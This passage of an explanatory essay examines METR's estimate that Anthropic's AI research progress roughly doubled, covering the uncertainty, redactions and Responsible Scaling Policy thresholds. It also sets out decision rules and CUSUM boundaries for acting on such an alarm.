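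METR's overall judgement was less precise than its interval for the slope ratio. Most project staff thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The wider range makes sense because a statistical interval doesn't cover the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects.

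According to Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, the strongest objection came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run and that larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the slope ratio to about 1.4, so the choice between joined and separate lines matters as much here as it did for the 2024 acceleration. METR's reanalyses with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and fewer models nearly all gave a ratio of about two, but most of them would have the same problem if they didn't allow for a jump.

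The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thought that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026 (Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80%), but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express reports that staff who used the best internal model said it made them 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such answers are hard to interpret, and METR's earlier review had faulted Anthropic for relying on a similar survey. The timing is somewhat better evidence of AI's role, since the acceleration seems to start around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

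Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. thezvi reports that the full assessment ran to about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The index scores got so much attention partly because they were among the few things METR could publish. This also weakens Ord's objection, which concerns only the published part of the assessment.

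Anthropic largely accepted the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

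### What the alarm is for

The slope ratio mattered because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* links capability thresholds to safeguards. One way to cross the threshold for automated AI research is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic takes to mean two years of progress in one, for reasons that probably relate to automation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap once it reached the threshold. Rodriguez describes the planned measures as making Anthropic's models much harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

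The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. No method in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the conclusion depended on how Anthropic handled the uncertainty. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed that threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. If the trend changed in October 2025, the filing came more than a year later.

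A missed break and a false alarm have different costs. If Anthropic misses a real doubling, stronger models arrive before the safeguards do, and each of them may help to build the next one sooner. If it raises a false alarm, it spends money on security and monitoring before it needs to, and may slow its research. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and p the probability that progress has really doubled. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

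p > F / (F + M)

If a missed acceleration and an early precaution are equally bad, Anthropic should act once p exceeds 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should act once p exceeds 10%. Waiting until the best estimate of the slope ratio passes 2 amounts to choosing the 50% threshold, because at that point the true ratio is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. A company that considers a miss much worse than an early precaution should therefore act well before its best estimate reaches 2.

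This rule can be applied roughly to METR's figures. If the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is read as a 95% probability range, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is between 40% and 55%, depending on how one treats the interval's asymmetry. But Anthropic looks for a doubling attributable to AI. If AI causes 80% of the speed-up, the total ratio must reach 2.25 for AI's share to amount to a doubling, and the chance of that is only 20% to 30%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the first probability is close to the threshold and the second is clearly below it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, both probabilities are far above the threshold.

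The best boundary for a CUSUM also depends on how harmful delays and false alarms are. The table again uses the quarterly index, with growth rising from 8 to 15.5 points a year and a break every five years on average. The last column shows how bad one quarter's delay must be, relative to one false alarm, for each boundary to be the best of the four.

| Boundary h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Best if a quarter's delay costs |
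|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 2.5 quarters | More than 70% of a false alarm |
| 3 | 29 years | 3.0 quarters | 30% to 70% |
| 4 | 84 years | 3.4 quarters | 10% to 30% |
| 5 | 233 years | 3.7 quarters | Less than 10% |

Raising the boundary from 2 to 5 makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer but adds less than four months to the delay, because the gap from the old line grows every quarter. A fairly strict alarm therefore adds little delay when the change of slope is large and the series is clean. The trade-off is much worse when the old line is uncertain or its errors carry over. False alarms are then far more common than in the table, and making them rare again requires a higher boundary and a longer delay.

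A developer can set different boundaries for different responses. Inviting outside evaluators costs little if the alarm is false, so a 10% chance of a doubling may justify it, whereas pausing a training run is expensive and needs stronger evidence. The developer can also easily reverse some precautions, but it can't take back a stolen model. It should publish its boundaries before the next model's scores come in, along with the benchmarks, the rule for choosing the break and how it will treat jumps. Anthropic's first three slope ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 on the same data, and the company that chooses among such figures also bears the cost of an alarm.
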